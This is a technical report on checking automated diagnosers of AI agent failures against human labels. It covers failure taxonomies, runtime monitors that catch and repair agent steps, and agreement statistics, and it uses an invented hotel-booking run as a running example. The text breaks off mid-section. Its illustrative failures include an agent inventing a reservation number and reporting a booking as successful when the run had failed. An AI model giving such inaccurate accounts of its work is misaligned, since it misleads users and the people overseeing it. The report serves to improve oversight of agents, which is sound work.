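# Validating Automated Diagnosis of AI Agent Failures Against Human Labels

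## What an automated failure diagnosis says and what it is used for

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own by calling software tools, reading what they return and deciding what to do next. The harness is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and step limits. When an agent fails, a second automated system, called a diagnoser, can read the record of the run and report what went wrong and where. That diagnosis can trigger a retry, a repair, a stop or a handover to a person. This report is about what evidence should exist before anyone lets a diagnoser trigger those actions unattended.

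A trajectory is the record of an agent's run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information at each step: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and the observation that came back. Many failures are visible only in the trajectory. A conventional program usually throws an exception near the fault, whereas an agent can finish without an error message and deliver a wrong result because of a decision it made forty steps earlier.

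People can find that decision by reading, but slowly. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotating 115 failed runs took 20 to 24 minutes per trajectory. The paper's automated alternatives are appealing because they cost between 5 and 18 US cents per trajectory.

A developer may use a diagnosis to change a prompt. Huo and colleagues also describe systems that restart the agent from the faulty step with corrected context, systems that store the lesson for later runs, and alerts that send unusual trajectories to domain experts. A wrong diagnosis wastes an hour or so of a developer's time, but if it triggers an automatic retry, the agent can send a payment twice.

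### A booking that goes wrong

Suppose a user in London asks a travel agent program to book a Lisbon hotel for two nights from 03/04, meaning 3 April. The harness has a planner and a checker, which is meant to compare each booking with the user's other travel documents before payment. An invented trajectory follows.

1. The planner receives the request.
2. The planner opens the user's profile. The tool returns a British address and a day/month date format.
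3. The planner writes that check-in is on March 4 and searches for rooms on that date.
4. The search tool returns three hotels. The planner picks the cheapest, which is non-refundable.
5. The checker opens the user's flight confirmation, which gives an arrival on 3 April, and approves the booking anyway.
6. The planner pays.
7. The planner tells the user that the room is booked.

A diagnoser may report up to five things about this run, and each of them can be right while the others are wrong.

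An automated diagnosis may report whether the run failed at all. This run failed, although every tool call was valid and the agent reported success in its last message. Much of the research omits this output. For example, the diagnoser that Barke and colleagues built takes as input a trajectory that someone has already identified as a failure. In operation, nobody has identified the failure beforehand unless the user complains.

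A diagnosis may name the responsible step. Step 3 is the obvious answer, since the date goes wrong there and is never corrected. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would instead choose step 5, the checker, because it looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable and treats a mistake as recoverable while a later component has the explicit duty to catch it. Both answers are consistent with the log but use different definitions of the responsible step, so a diagnoser that follows one definition will score badly against labels based on the other.

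An automated diagnosis may assign a failure category from a fixed list. Barke and colleagues use nine categories, and Microsoft's announcement of their system, *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, describes each in one line. Here are those descriptions, with invented examples from hotel booking.

| Category | How it could look in a hotel booking |
|---|---|
| Plan adherence failure | The agent skips a confirmation that its instructions require |
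| Invention of new information | The agent reports a reservation number that no tool returned |
| Invalid invocation | The search call lacks a check-out date |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent takes a nightly price for the total |
| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent plans for 4 March when the user meant 3 April |
| Under-specified user intent | The user never named a city |
| Intent not supported | The user wants a flight changed and the agent has only hotel tools |
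| Guardrails triggered | A spending limit blocks the payment |
| System failure | The booking site does not respond |

The Lisbon run fits the fifth row. It arguably fits the fourth too, because the profile had returned the date format and the planner did not use it.

The fourth possible output is whether the agent or the task was at fault. If the profile lacked the address and the date format, 03/04 would be ambiguous however carefully the agent read it. The last four categories in the table all cover failures caused at least partly by something outside the agent. In the first version of the AgentRx data, they made up about 38% of the failures in retail customer service, 33% in incident management and 30% in web and file tasks. A team that counted all of these as agent errors would spend part of its time looking for agent faults that did not exist. The division is not always clear, because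 an agent that guessed the date when it could have asked the user shares the blame.

The last element is the route, the action that the diagnosis triggers. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) explains that the route should depend on the kind of failure, because a plain retry works for a temporary network fault but treats a timeout, a malformed argument and a wrong choice of tool alike. The route also depends on the state of the world. In the Lisbon run, a retry might well get the date right, but the user would then have two rooms booked. Going back to step 3 with the correct date is a good repair only before step 6, because after that the first room still needs to be cancelled.

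*Sentry* (2026) describes a system that does such routing during a run. At each step, the system examines the agent's current action and the five most recent cycles of reasoning, action and observation. If the action does not fit the format that the environment requires, the system sends the agent the invalid action, the relevant context and the required format, and tells it to output only a corrected action. If the format is fine, the system looks for stalled progress and for reasoning that the evidence does not support. If it finds either, it writes a short diagnosis and uses it to retrieve advice from a playbook of earlier recoveries. Every action in the Lisbon run would pass the format check, so only the second check could catch the problem with the date.

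A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a correct route, so the route needs its own validation. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* reports 2026 experiments on cloud software in which the model still produced many invalid recovery actions after identifying both the failing service and the type of fault.

### Rules, judges and trained models

A rule is a fixed check that a computer runs on the trajectory. For the travel agent, one rule might require the check-in date to match the arrival date on the flight confirmation. Rules take little compute, return the same answer every time, and can be inspected by anyone, but they miss failures that nobody thought to write a rule for. It is also easy to make the mistake of testing rules on the same failures used to write them, which they will naturally catch. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) avoids this mistake.

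A judge is a language model prompted to read a trajectory and give a verdict. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of showing the judge the log. In the all-at-once method, the judge receives the complete log and names the responsible agent and step in a single answer, but it can miss a small mistake in a long log. In the step-by-step method, it receives the log one step at a time and stops when it decides that the decisive error has occurred, so it must judge each step before seeing the consequences. In binary search, the judge picks the half of the log that contains the error and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions, and a wrong choice early on excludes the correct step from the rest of the search.

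The third kind is a model that learns from labelled examples. Training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the labels that people, or some other procedure, attached to past failures. A simple classifier might take a few measurements, such as the number of repeated tool calls, and return a probability of failure, which a chosen cut-off converts to a yes or no. Larger models read the text itself. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses one of these, AgenTracer, as a comparison. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train an open language model with 8 billion parameters on 2,500 failed trajectories, each with a labelled step. AgenTracer outputs a step along with its reasoning.

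*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes the tradeoff between judges and trained models. Strong judges are expensive to run and can be unreliable on long trajectories. Trained models need step labels, which are costly and often ambiguous because finding the decisive step can require domain knowledge. A trained model also learns the errors in its human labels. A judge can produce a diagnosis without labels, but checking whether that diagnosis is correct still requires them.

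Many working systems mix the kinds. Barke and colleagues built one that writes its own rules from the tool descriptions, the written task policy and the trajectory so far. Each rule has a guard, which determines whether the rule applies at a given step, and an assertion, which must hold if it does. In one of their examples, a shop assistant agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. The guard matched the step that looked up the product, and the assertion counted the options in the tool's response and compared the total with the agent's number. Program code evaluates some assertions, and a language model evaluates those that only natural language can express. The system logs each violation with its step number and evidence. A judge then reads the log alongside the trajectory and picks the critical step and the failure category. It may overrule the violations if the context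 supports a different conclusion.

That freedom matters because a violation can be real and still misleading. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which the agent in charge planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. Their system picked out a safety block much later, at step 51, and returned the category for blocked actions. The block did happen, but it was a consequence of the earlier error.

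### How the task took shape

Four projects from 2025 and 2026 largely define what diagnosers now try to do. They collected different kinds of human labels, so a score on one does not carry over to another.

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) classifies failures by kind. For an early version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, four expert annotators studied traces from five multi-agent systems and identified 18 failure modes in four groups. The later version has 14 modes in three groups. Annotators using MAST mark which modes occur in a run. Barke and colleagues note that it supplies no reference label for the critical step, which makes it better suited to describing how a system tends to fail than to repairing one run.

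Zhang and colleagues asked instead who failed and when, and named their dataset Who&When. It holds 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, each failure labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. They define the decisive step counterfactually. Z(τ) is 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ′ is the trajectory that results from replacing the action at step t with a correct one and letting the run continue. Step t is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. The decisive step is the earliest such error, and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. The best method for identifying agents was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method did best on steps, at 14.2%. Some of the labels have since been disputed, partly because the logs omit the inputs the agents received.

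*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) covers every error in a run, whether or not it caused the task to fail. Annotators examined each span, or logged operation such as a model call or a tool call, in 148 traces. For each error they recorded the location, category, evidence, a description and an impact of low, medium or high. They found 841 errors, between five and six per trace. Nearly 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow an instruction, and many of these did little damage. A diagnoser can therefore do well on TRAIL by finding minor errors, but a list of minor errors does not tell an operator which one to fix. In practice, the best model that spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both category and location right only 11% of the time.

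Barke and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those the agent later recovered from. They then worked backward from the end of the run to the earliest failure the agent did not recover from, and categorized that failure. The first release, in February 2026, held 29 retail customer service runs from the benchmark τ-bench; 42 runs of Flash, an incident management system at Microsoft; and 44 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. The two-stage procedure is worth the extra work for Magentic-One, where the annotators counted 295 failures in the 44 runs. A later version adds a fourth domain and brings the total to 170 runs.

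The 2025 percentages come from models that stronger ones have since replaced, and diagnosis methods have also changed. Chen and colleagues identified the correct step 30.3% of the time on their own dataset, which includes the agents' full inputs. The current version of AgentRx reports 42.7% on τ-bench and 82.5% on Flash. The Flash figure should be read with caution because the median Flash run has three steps, so a random guess would be right about a third of the time.

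The newest large dataset, Who&When Pro, reverses this procedure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's builders started with successful runs, injected a controlled error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed. They therefore know where each error is, but the injected failures may not resemble those that agents produce on their own.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose people examine 100 hotel bookings and find 20 failures. A diagnoser flags 25 of the same bookings, including 15 of the 20 failures.

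Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real failures:

precision = correctly flagged failures ÷ all flagged runs = 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60

Recall is the share of real failures that the diagnoser flags:

recall = correctly flagged failures ÷ all real failures = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75

Precision and recall trade off against each other. A diagnoser that flags every run has perfect recall, but its precision equals the base rate, the share of all runs that failed, which is 0.20 here. Which measure matters more depends on how the flag is used. Low precision wastes a reviewer's time if a flag only sends the run for review, but it cancels good bookings if a flag triggers a cancellation.

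Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share expected if each rater flagged cases at random at their own overall rate. In the example both sides mark 15 runs as failed and 70 as fine, so p_o = 0.85. The agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. Correcting for chance matters because a diagnoser that never flagged anything would agree with people on 80 of the 100 runs, yet its kappa would be 0.

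Kappa also reveals disagreements that totals hide. If humans labeled 20 of 100 runs as failures and a diagnoser flagged 20 different runs, the failure rates would match, but kappa would be −0.25, which is worse than chance. A system that acts on individual runs needs case-level agreement, meaning that the diagnoser and the human labels agree on the same runs.

AUROC applies when the diagnoser returns a score rather than a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The first failed run scores higher than all three successful runs, which counts as 3. The second scores higher than one and ties with another, which counts as 1.5. The total is 4.5 out of 6 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and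 a perfect ordering is 1. AUROC depends only on the ordering of the scores, so it can't be used to choose the cut-off above which a run should be stopped, and a diagnoser with a high AUROC can still have a badly chosen cut-off.

Named steps have to be scored differently because there are many possible answers. The usual score is the share of runs in which the diagnoser names exactly the labelled step. *DeFA* (2026) also reports the share in which the named step is within one step of the label and within three, and notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. The responsible agent is easier to identify than the step. If the label is step 3, a diagnoser that blamed step 6 of the Lisbon booking would get the step wrong but still get credit for naming the planner. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the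 same point in general and adds that one score can rise without the other. A repair that restarts the run from the faulty step requires knowing the step, not only the agent.

### The argument for trusting a diagnosis

Anyone who connects a diagnoser to an automatic route relies on an argument with five premises, even if they haven't written it down. A good score on one premise cannot make up for the failure of another.

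1. **People agree on the labels.** If one careful reader blames the planner in the Lisbon run and another blames the checker, a diagnoser can match only one of them, and its score will depend on whose label happened to enter the dataset.

2. **The diagnoser reproduces those labels case by case, on an adequate sample.** Adequate means enough runs, and enough of the rare and costly failures. Twenty date errors tell an operator very little about double payments.

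3. **The labels name causes.** Suppose the search tool had a hidden fault and swapped day and month whatever it received. Every reader, and the diagnoser too, could settle on step 3, and correcting step 3 would still produce a room on the wrong date.

4. **The agreement holds on new models, tasks and harnesses.** The runs met in operation differ from the runs used for validation, a difference known as shift. A newer model may read dates perfectly and fail by cancelling reservations that it should have left alone, a failure that nobody had labelled.

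5. **Acting on the diagnosis improves outcomes and limits harm.** Interventions rescue some runs that would have failed and ruin some that would have succeeded. A rule that pauses every booking with an ambiguous date will save a few travellers from the wrong week, and it will lose others their room while the agent waits for a reply.

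## How far people agree on why an agent failed

Published figures for human agreement on failure labels range from 0.09 to 0.91, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the annotators had to decide and what they saw before deciding, so no single number is enough to decide whether the first premise holds.

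### Four ways to make a label

In blind independent labelling, two or more people read the same run and label it without seeing each other's answers. Only this protocol shows how often a second careful reader would reach the same answer unaided. But it leaves disagreements unresolved, and most datasets need one label per run.

In discussion to consensus, annotators who disagree talk until they settle on an answer. Their agreement afterwards is 100% because the procedure does not end until they agree, so that figure does not measure how ambiguous the runs were. A persuasive annotator may also have talked a colleague into an answer that another pair would have decided against.

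With a majority vote, each run gets the label that at least two of three annotators chose, and the dataset leaves out the third annotator's label if it differs. Runs on which all three differ have no majority. If the team drops those runs before computing agreement, the agreement figure will be too high.

In the fourth method, a language model drafts labels and people correct them, which is faster than labelling from scratch. But people tend to accept plausible labels they would not have chosen themselves, an effect known as anchoring. Two annotators who accept the same wrong label agree, so anchoring can raise measured agreement while making the labels worse.

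### TraceElephant and Krippendorff's alpha

Chen and colleagues combined several of these methods for their dataset, TraceElephant, which holds 220 failed runs. Their three annotators each had at least a year's experience of building and debugging multi-agent systems. In the first round, the annotators worked alone. They named the responsible component and the decisive step, and noted whether they were confident. In the second, all three discussed every run that anyone had marked as uncertain until they agreed. In the last round, each annotator reviewed some of the others' labels, and the group reopened any that looked inconsistent.

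The agreement figures come from the first round: a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Alpha compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

When every run has the same number of labels, D_o is the share of pairs of labels on the same run that differ, and D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole pool differ. Suppose two annotators label ten failed hotel bookings. Both blame the planner in five and the checker in three. They split on the other two, with one blaming the planner and the other the checker, so D_o is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20. The pool holds 12 labels for the planner and 8 for the checker, so D_e is 2 × 12 × 8 ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.505. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.505, or about 0.60, although the annotators agreed on eight of the ten bookings.

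Alpha can be calculated for any number of annotators, even with some labels missing, but a run with only one label contributes nothing to it. This makes the TraceElephant figures hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues write that they distributed the failed runs evenly among the three annotators. If each run had gone to only one annotator, they could not have calculated alpha, so at least some runs must have had two or three independent labels. The paper does not state which runs or how many, so the alpha of 0.64 could be based on all 220 runs or on a small subset.

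For steps, alpha also depends on whether the analyst treats all disagreements as equal or treats steps 3 and 4 as closer together than steps 3 and 40. The second choice usually gives a higher alpha. Chen and colleagues do not report which they used.

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. By that standard, the agent labels are usable with caution, and the step labels, as the annotators first wrote them, fall just short. The later rounds may well have improved them. But the second round covered only runs that an annotator had marked as uncertain, so a confident mistake on a run with a single annotator would remain unless the last round happened to include that run. A new group would have to label the same runs without seeing the existing labels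 to show how good the final labels are.

### Where the error is, and what kind it is

People agree much more on where an error occurred than on what type it is. The largest gap is in Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025), a blog post by a company that builds evaluation tools for agents. Expert annotators reviewed about 50 failed runs of the customer service benchmark τ-bench, going through roughly 700 logged operations one at a time. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.865 for the location of errors. When they also had to pick an error type from a fixed list, alpha for the type was 0.094, barely better than chance.

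Annotators who chose different types often wrote similar criticisms in their own words, so they may have seen the same problem. Classifying those criticisms afterwards gave an alpha of 0.759. In the Lisbon booking, for example, two annotators could describe the error at step 3 in much the same words but file it differently because it fits two categories.

The 0.759 is harder to interpret than the other two figures because Atla does not say how many annotators took part, or who or what sorted the criticisms into types. If a single model sorted them all, part of the agreement comes from the model sorting similar sentences the same way.

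Other datasets show the same gap in a milder form. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrajErrBench, a benchmark of 486 failed runs, with 400 from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software engineering tasks. Three people labelled each run. On τ²-bench, their Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.91 for the critical step but only 0.41 for whether the mistake contradicted the task instructions, the earlier history or the same step. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 0.67 and 0.38.

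Part of this difference comes from how kappa corrects for chance agreement. Two of those categories cover nearly 99% of the τ²-bench labels, so annotators choosing at random at those rates would agree almost half the time. Raw agreement of 68.9% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.41. An average run has about 29 steps, so two annotators would rarely pick the same step by chance, and kappa for the step stays close to the raw agreement of 91.2%.

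*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic agent runs, about half of them unsafe. Each unsafe run has a label for the source of the risk, the failure mode and the resulting harm. Three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs using the written definitions. Their raw agreement with the benchmark's labels averaged 84.7% for the source, 84.7% for the harm and 67.3% for the failure mode, which has 14 categories, some of them similar. The paper does not report how often the students agreed with each other.

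The best model in the study matched the failure mode label 16.5% of the time, about 50 points below the students. The comparison is rough because the model labeled all the unsafe runs and the students labeled only 50 of them. Poor human agreement lowers the score that a diagnoser can reasonably reach, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

When a system uses the failure category to choose a retry or a repair, disagreement about the category matters in practice only if the disputed categories lead to different actions. Both categories that fit the Lisbon error lead to the same action, which is to search again with the right date. A team can therefore measure agreement on the action as well as on the category, and merge categories that annotators confuse and operators handle the same way.

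### When annotators mark every faulty step

The annotators of TraceElephant and TrajErrBench had to choose one step per run. Kim and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs on open-ended research and web tasks. The researchers recruited three experts through the freelance platform Upwork, interviewed them about how they would annotate a log, and checked their work on test cases. The experts had from five to more than ten years of relevant experience. Each independently labelled every step of every run and, for each faulty step, wrote down why it was a failure and what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

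All three experts in the study by In and colleagues agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them had flagged. Two agreed on 27.8%, and only one expert flagged the other 56.1%. The study also reports that pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. That figure evidently covers only flagged steps, because the shares above imply that two experts disagreed on an average of 56% of those steps.

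That choice of denominator makes a large difference because most steps in a long run are fine, and two annotators who leave the same 25 steps unmarked have agreed 25 times. The MP-Bench percentages leave out these agreements, whereas an alpha computed over all steps includes them. Atla's annotators also marked errors step by step, and some of the gap between their 0.865 and the MP-Bench result must come from the difference in measures.

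The tasks probably account for some of the rest. An agent on τ-bench works for a shop or an airline under a written policy, and annotators can check each action against it. An agent looking for an obscure fact on the web may have several sensible ways to proceed, and annotators have no written policy for judging between them. The TrajErrBench results are consistent with this, since agreement was higher on customer service than on software, although the software runs were also about four times as long. A team therefore can't assume that an agreement figure from one domain, such as customer refunds, will hold in another, such as literature searches.

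### What a draft does to the labels

TrajErrBench's high agreement on steps may also be due to what the annotators were shown. Before they started, Qi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 label every run, and the annotators saw all three drafts. They also saw the benchmark's own account of the failure, such as unmet database conditions or failing software tests. That account is legitimate evidence and could raise agreement for good reasons. The drafts are more worrying because annotators could agree by following the same suggestions.

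Qi and colleagues checked for anchoring by counting how often each model's draft matched the final human label. On τ²-bench the matches ranged from 53.2% for GPT-5.4 to 76.8% for Gemini. On SWE-Bench Pro they ranged from 31.4% for Gemini to 55.8% for GPT-5.4. No model's drafts matched all the labels, so the annotators did not simply copy one model throughout. But a match of 76.8% could mean either that the model was right and the annotators found the same steps themselves, or that they accepted its suggestions. The annotators could also have chosen whichever step two of the three drafts shared.

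One way to separate these explanations is to have a control group of annotators label the same runs without drafts, then compare the results. Another is to plant a few wrong drafts and count how many the annotators leave uncorrected. Qi and colleagues report neither. In their pilot on 50 other runs, for which they describe no drafts, three annotators marked every local error and reached a kappa of only 0.54. Because the annotators' task was also different in the pilot, its result cannot show how much the drafts contributed to the 0.91.

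Figures from ATBench are weak evidence that the effect can be large. A language model generated the runs and their original labels, then two reviewers checked each run and a third settled differences. The reviewers changed the failure mode in 67 of roughly 500 unsafe runs, about 13%. The three students, who worked from the definitions, disagreed with the corrected failure mode about 33% of the time. The reviewers belonged to the author team and presumably knew the categories better. They also had the easier task of judging whether the run supported an existing label, and a label can be defensible without being the one a fresh reader would choose. This difference in task is still a reason not to describe an audit of draft labels as independent human labelling.

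The SWE-Bench Pro agreement figure in TrajErrBench is too high for a separate reason. Qi and colleagues started with 110 runs but kept only the 86 on which at least two of three annotators chose the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on those 86. No pair agreed on any of the 24 discarded runs, so including them lowers pairwise agreement to about 52%. All three annotators agreed on only about 43 of the original 110. Discarding ambiguous runs makes for a cleaner test of a diagnoser, but a diagnoser in use will still encounter such runs.

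### A second look at Who&When

Disagreement among annotators can remain in the finished labels. Who&When's annotators worked independently, then reconciled their differences through discussion. They had been unsure about 15 to 30% of cases and had initially disagreed on about 20%. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, and judged the reference label uncertain in 14.

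Nine of the 14 runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own plan and errors. In one run, the agents first scrolled through a website to find a page, then tried its calendar, and made four attempts in all. It is hard to defend choosing a single decisive step for that whole session. In five runs, two agents shared the blame. During the calendar attempt, for example, the agent in charge told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven runs, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

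Models scored higher on runs whose labels Ma and colleagues considered certain. GPT-5 named the labelled step 53% of the time on those 15 runs, against 7% on the other 14. For GPT-4o the figures were 44% and 24%. The samples are very small, and the researchers came to suspect the labels while comparing them with model outputs. Seeing a model contradict a label may have made them more likely to doubt it, which would explain part of the gap. Long, tangled runs may also be hard for both people and models to diagnose, which would lead to doubtful labels and low scores without one causing the other.

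Labels can also be doubtful because evidence is missing. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure because the logs omit the agents' inputs. In the Lisbon example, an annotator who could not see the user's profile would have no reason to prefer April to March. More complete logs, rather than better instructions, would help annotators with these runs.

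### Error, or more than one right answer

A failure in a multi-agent system often has several valid attributions, according to In and colleagues, who argue that a benchmark should keep them. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and blames the step that departs from this. Another accepts an attempt to write code first and blames a later step. Each is right given their own view of what a good run would have looked like. The more usual response when experts name different steps is to treat at least one of them as mistaken, in which case the team should tighten the guidelines, train the annotators and settle the remaining cases by discussion.

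Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to state the difference. In their basic model, a label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true label, β_j the error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ_i the annotator's lasting tendencies, and σ_ijt passing influences such as tiredness. A second version allows the truth itself to differ between annotators. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all these sources of variation in a dataset of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. They did not study agent runs. Separating σ from the other terms in agent datasets would require some annotators to label the same run twice, weeks apart. None of the studies described here reports doing this, and without repeat labels a considered difference of opinion looks the same as a lapse of attention.

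The MP-Bench results are therefore weaker evidence for multiple valid answers than In and colleagues suggest. They asked experts to flag every incorrect action, including repeats of the same mistake. When only one expert flagged a step, that expert may have viewed the task differently, but the other two may also have been tired and missed an error in a 33-step log, or the one expert may have been too quick to flag it. Researchers could easily check by showing each expert the flags that only one of the others raised, with the reasons, and asking whether those flags are valid. Anchoring would inflate the number accepted, so the rejections would be more informative.

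There is good evidence for both views. The labels on the seven Who&When runs without a clear error at the labelled step look like mistakes, while the nine runs with several attempts seem to need more than one label. Annotation guidelines may matter too. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and gave GPT-4o a short reminder of the annotators' instructions, its accuracy on the hand-built part of Who&When rose from 6% to 24%. Because they made both changes at once, the reminder's share of the gain is unknown.

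The choice affects a diagnoser's score. In the Lisbon run, expert A blames the planner at step 3, and expert B blames the checker at step 5. A diagnoser that names step 5 would match expert B's step but not expert A's.

If there can be only one right answer, the same diagnosis can score differently under different guidelines. Here, a diagnosis of step 5 scores 0 under a rule that picks the earliest mistake nobody corrected, because the label is then step 3, but scores 1 under the rule that Chen and colleagues use, which makes step 5 the label.

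If both answers are valid, the reference contains both steps, each with half the votes. In and colleagues score such cases with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from web search that compares a ranked list with the best possible ranking. In its simplest form, each step in the diagnoser's list adds its share of the experts' votes divided by log₂(i + 1), where i is the step's position, and the sum is divided by the highest sum any list could reach. A list containing only step 5 totals 0.5. The best list has steps 3 and 5 in the first two places, in either order, and totals 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.585, or about 0.815. The diagnoser's nDCG is therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.815, or about 0.61.

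| Diagnoser's list | Exact match, label is step 3 | Exact match, label is step 5 | nDCG, both steps valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Step 5, then step 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Step 4, then step 5, then step 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| All seven steps in order | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

(The exact-match columns count only the first step on the list.)

The third row shows a problem with nDCG. Its list starts with step 4, where the planner picks the cheapest room. Neither expert blamed that step, and choosing another hotel would leave the date wrong. Yet this list scores higher than the one containing only step 5, because nDCG rises when a list includes more of the valid steps and falls only slightly when it includes extra ones. Even a diagnoser that blames every step scores 0.54 on this short run.

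Results on MP-Bench are limited evidence for the claim by In and colleagues that earlier benchmarks, not the models, were to blame for poor results. On the benchmark's hand-built systems, three combined answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on one version of nDCG, against 0.13 for random guessing, so the model clearly finds steps that experts object to. But that score is not comparable with the share of exact matches on Who&When, and it does not show that the model could pick the one step from which to restart a run.

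The choice between the two scores can depend on the intended use. A developer working through a list of suspicious steps benefits from seeing both steps 3 and 5, since the planner's date handling and the checker's approval rule are both worth fixing. An automatic repair has to restart from one step, so the team needs a written rule for picking it, annotators who apply the rule consistently, and a way to send runs to a person when they cannot. The team also needs to know whether changing the chosen step makes the run succeed, which even high human agreement cannot show. Ma and colleagues tested this by editing steps and running the agents again.

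### Votes of language models

A reference label may involve very little human judgment. *ReCast* describes a training set of 1,496 failed runs with a labelled step for each. Three language models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, read each log and named the step. All valid answers matched on 766 runs, and two of the three models agreed on another 346, so model votes decided about three quarters of the labels. People decided the remaining 384 after a manual review.

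Training on such labels is fine if the test labels come from people, as they do for Who&When and TraceElephant, two of the benchmarks in *ReCast*. Mistakes in the training labels will mostly make the trained model worse, and the test can reveal that. Using model votes as the reference in a validation study is a problem because the judge being tested may share the voting models' mistakes. If all three models misread 03/04 as 4 March, they miss the error at step 3 and blame a later step. A judge that uses one of the same models makes the same mistake and gets full marks. The score then measures agreement between models rather than agreement with people.

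Models can agree on a wrong answer because they have learned from similar text and tend to miss the same things. How often this happened in the *ReCast* labels is unknown, but the individual voters are far from reliable. When Qi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Who&When with their own prompt, it picked the human-labelled step in 47% of the runs by automatically assembled teams and 28% of the runs by the hand-built team. Ma and colleagues found some of those human labels doubtful, and unanimous votes are probably more accurate than single ones. Reviewing only the runs where the models disagreed cannot show how much more accurate, because it misses any error that all three models share. To find those errors, people would need to label a random sample of the 766 unanimous runs without seeing the models' votes.

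## Whether the diagnoser matches people on the same cases

Matching totals can hide disagreement about which runs failed, and also about how they failed. Suppose a reviewer and a diagnoser each sort the same 100 failed hotel bookings into three categories, and both put 40 under misread dates, 30 under tool errors and 30 under skipped confirmations. They could still have put different bookings in each category.

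| | Diagnoser: misread date | Diagnoser: tool error | Diagnoser: skipped confirmation | Reviewer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: misread date | 16 | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| Reviewer: tool error | 12 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| Reviewer: skipped confirmation | 12 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| Diagnoser's total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 16 + 9 + 9 = 34 bookings and disagree on the other 66. The agreement expected by chance is 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.30² = 0.34, so Cohen's kappa is 0. A program that assigned categories at random in these proportions would, on average, produce this table.

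The totals might be enough for a team that only wants to know what to fix first, since misread dates are the most common problem. But if the developers then fixed the date handling, a program that draws its labels at random would still report 40% misread dates. Automatically sending each booking for repair based on its diagnosis would fail even before that fix, because only 16 of the 40 bookings that this diagnoser would send for a date repair have a problem with the date. The second premise therefore requires case-level agreement.

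### The Compositional Collapse study

The most thorough published example uses transcripts of mathematical reasoning. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to compare how twelve language models fail at grade-school word problems in eleven languages. The models worked without tools, so the figures do not carry over to agents. But many agent studies use the same method, in which a judge reads each transcript and assigns a failure category from a fixed list.

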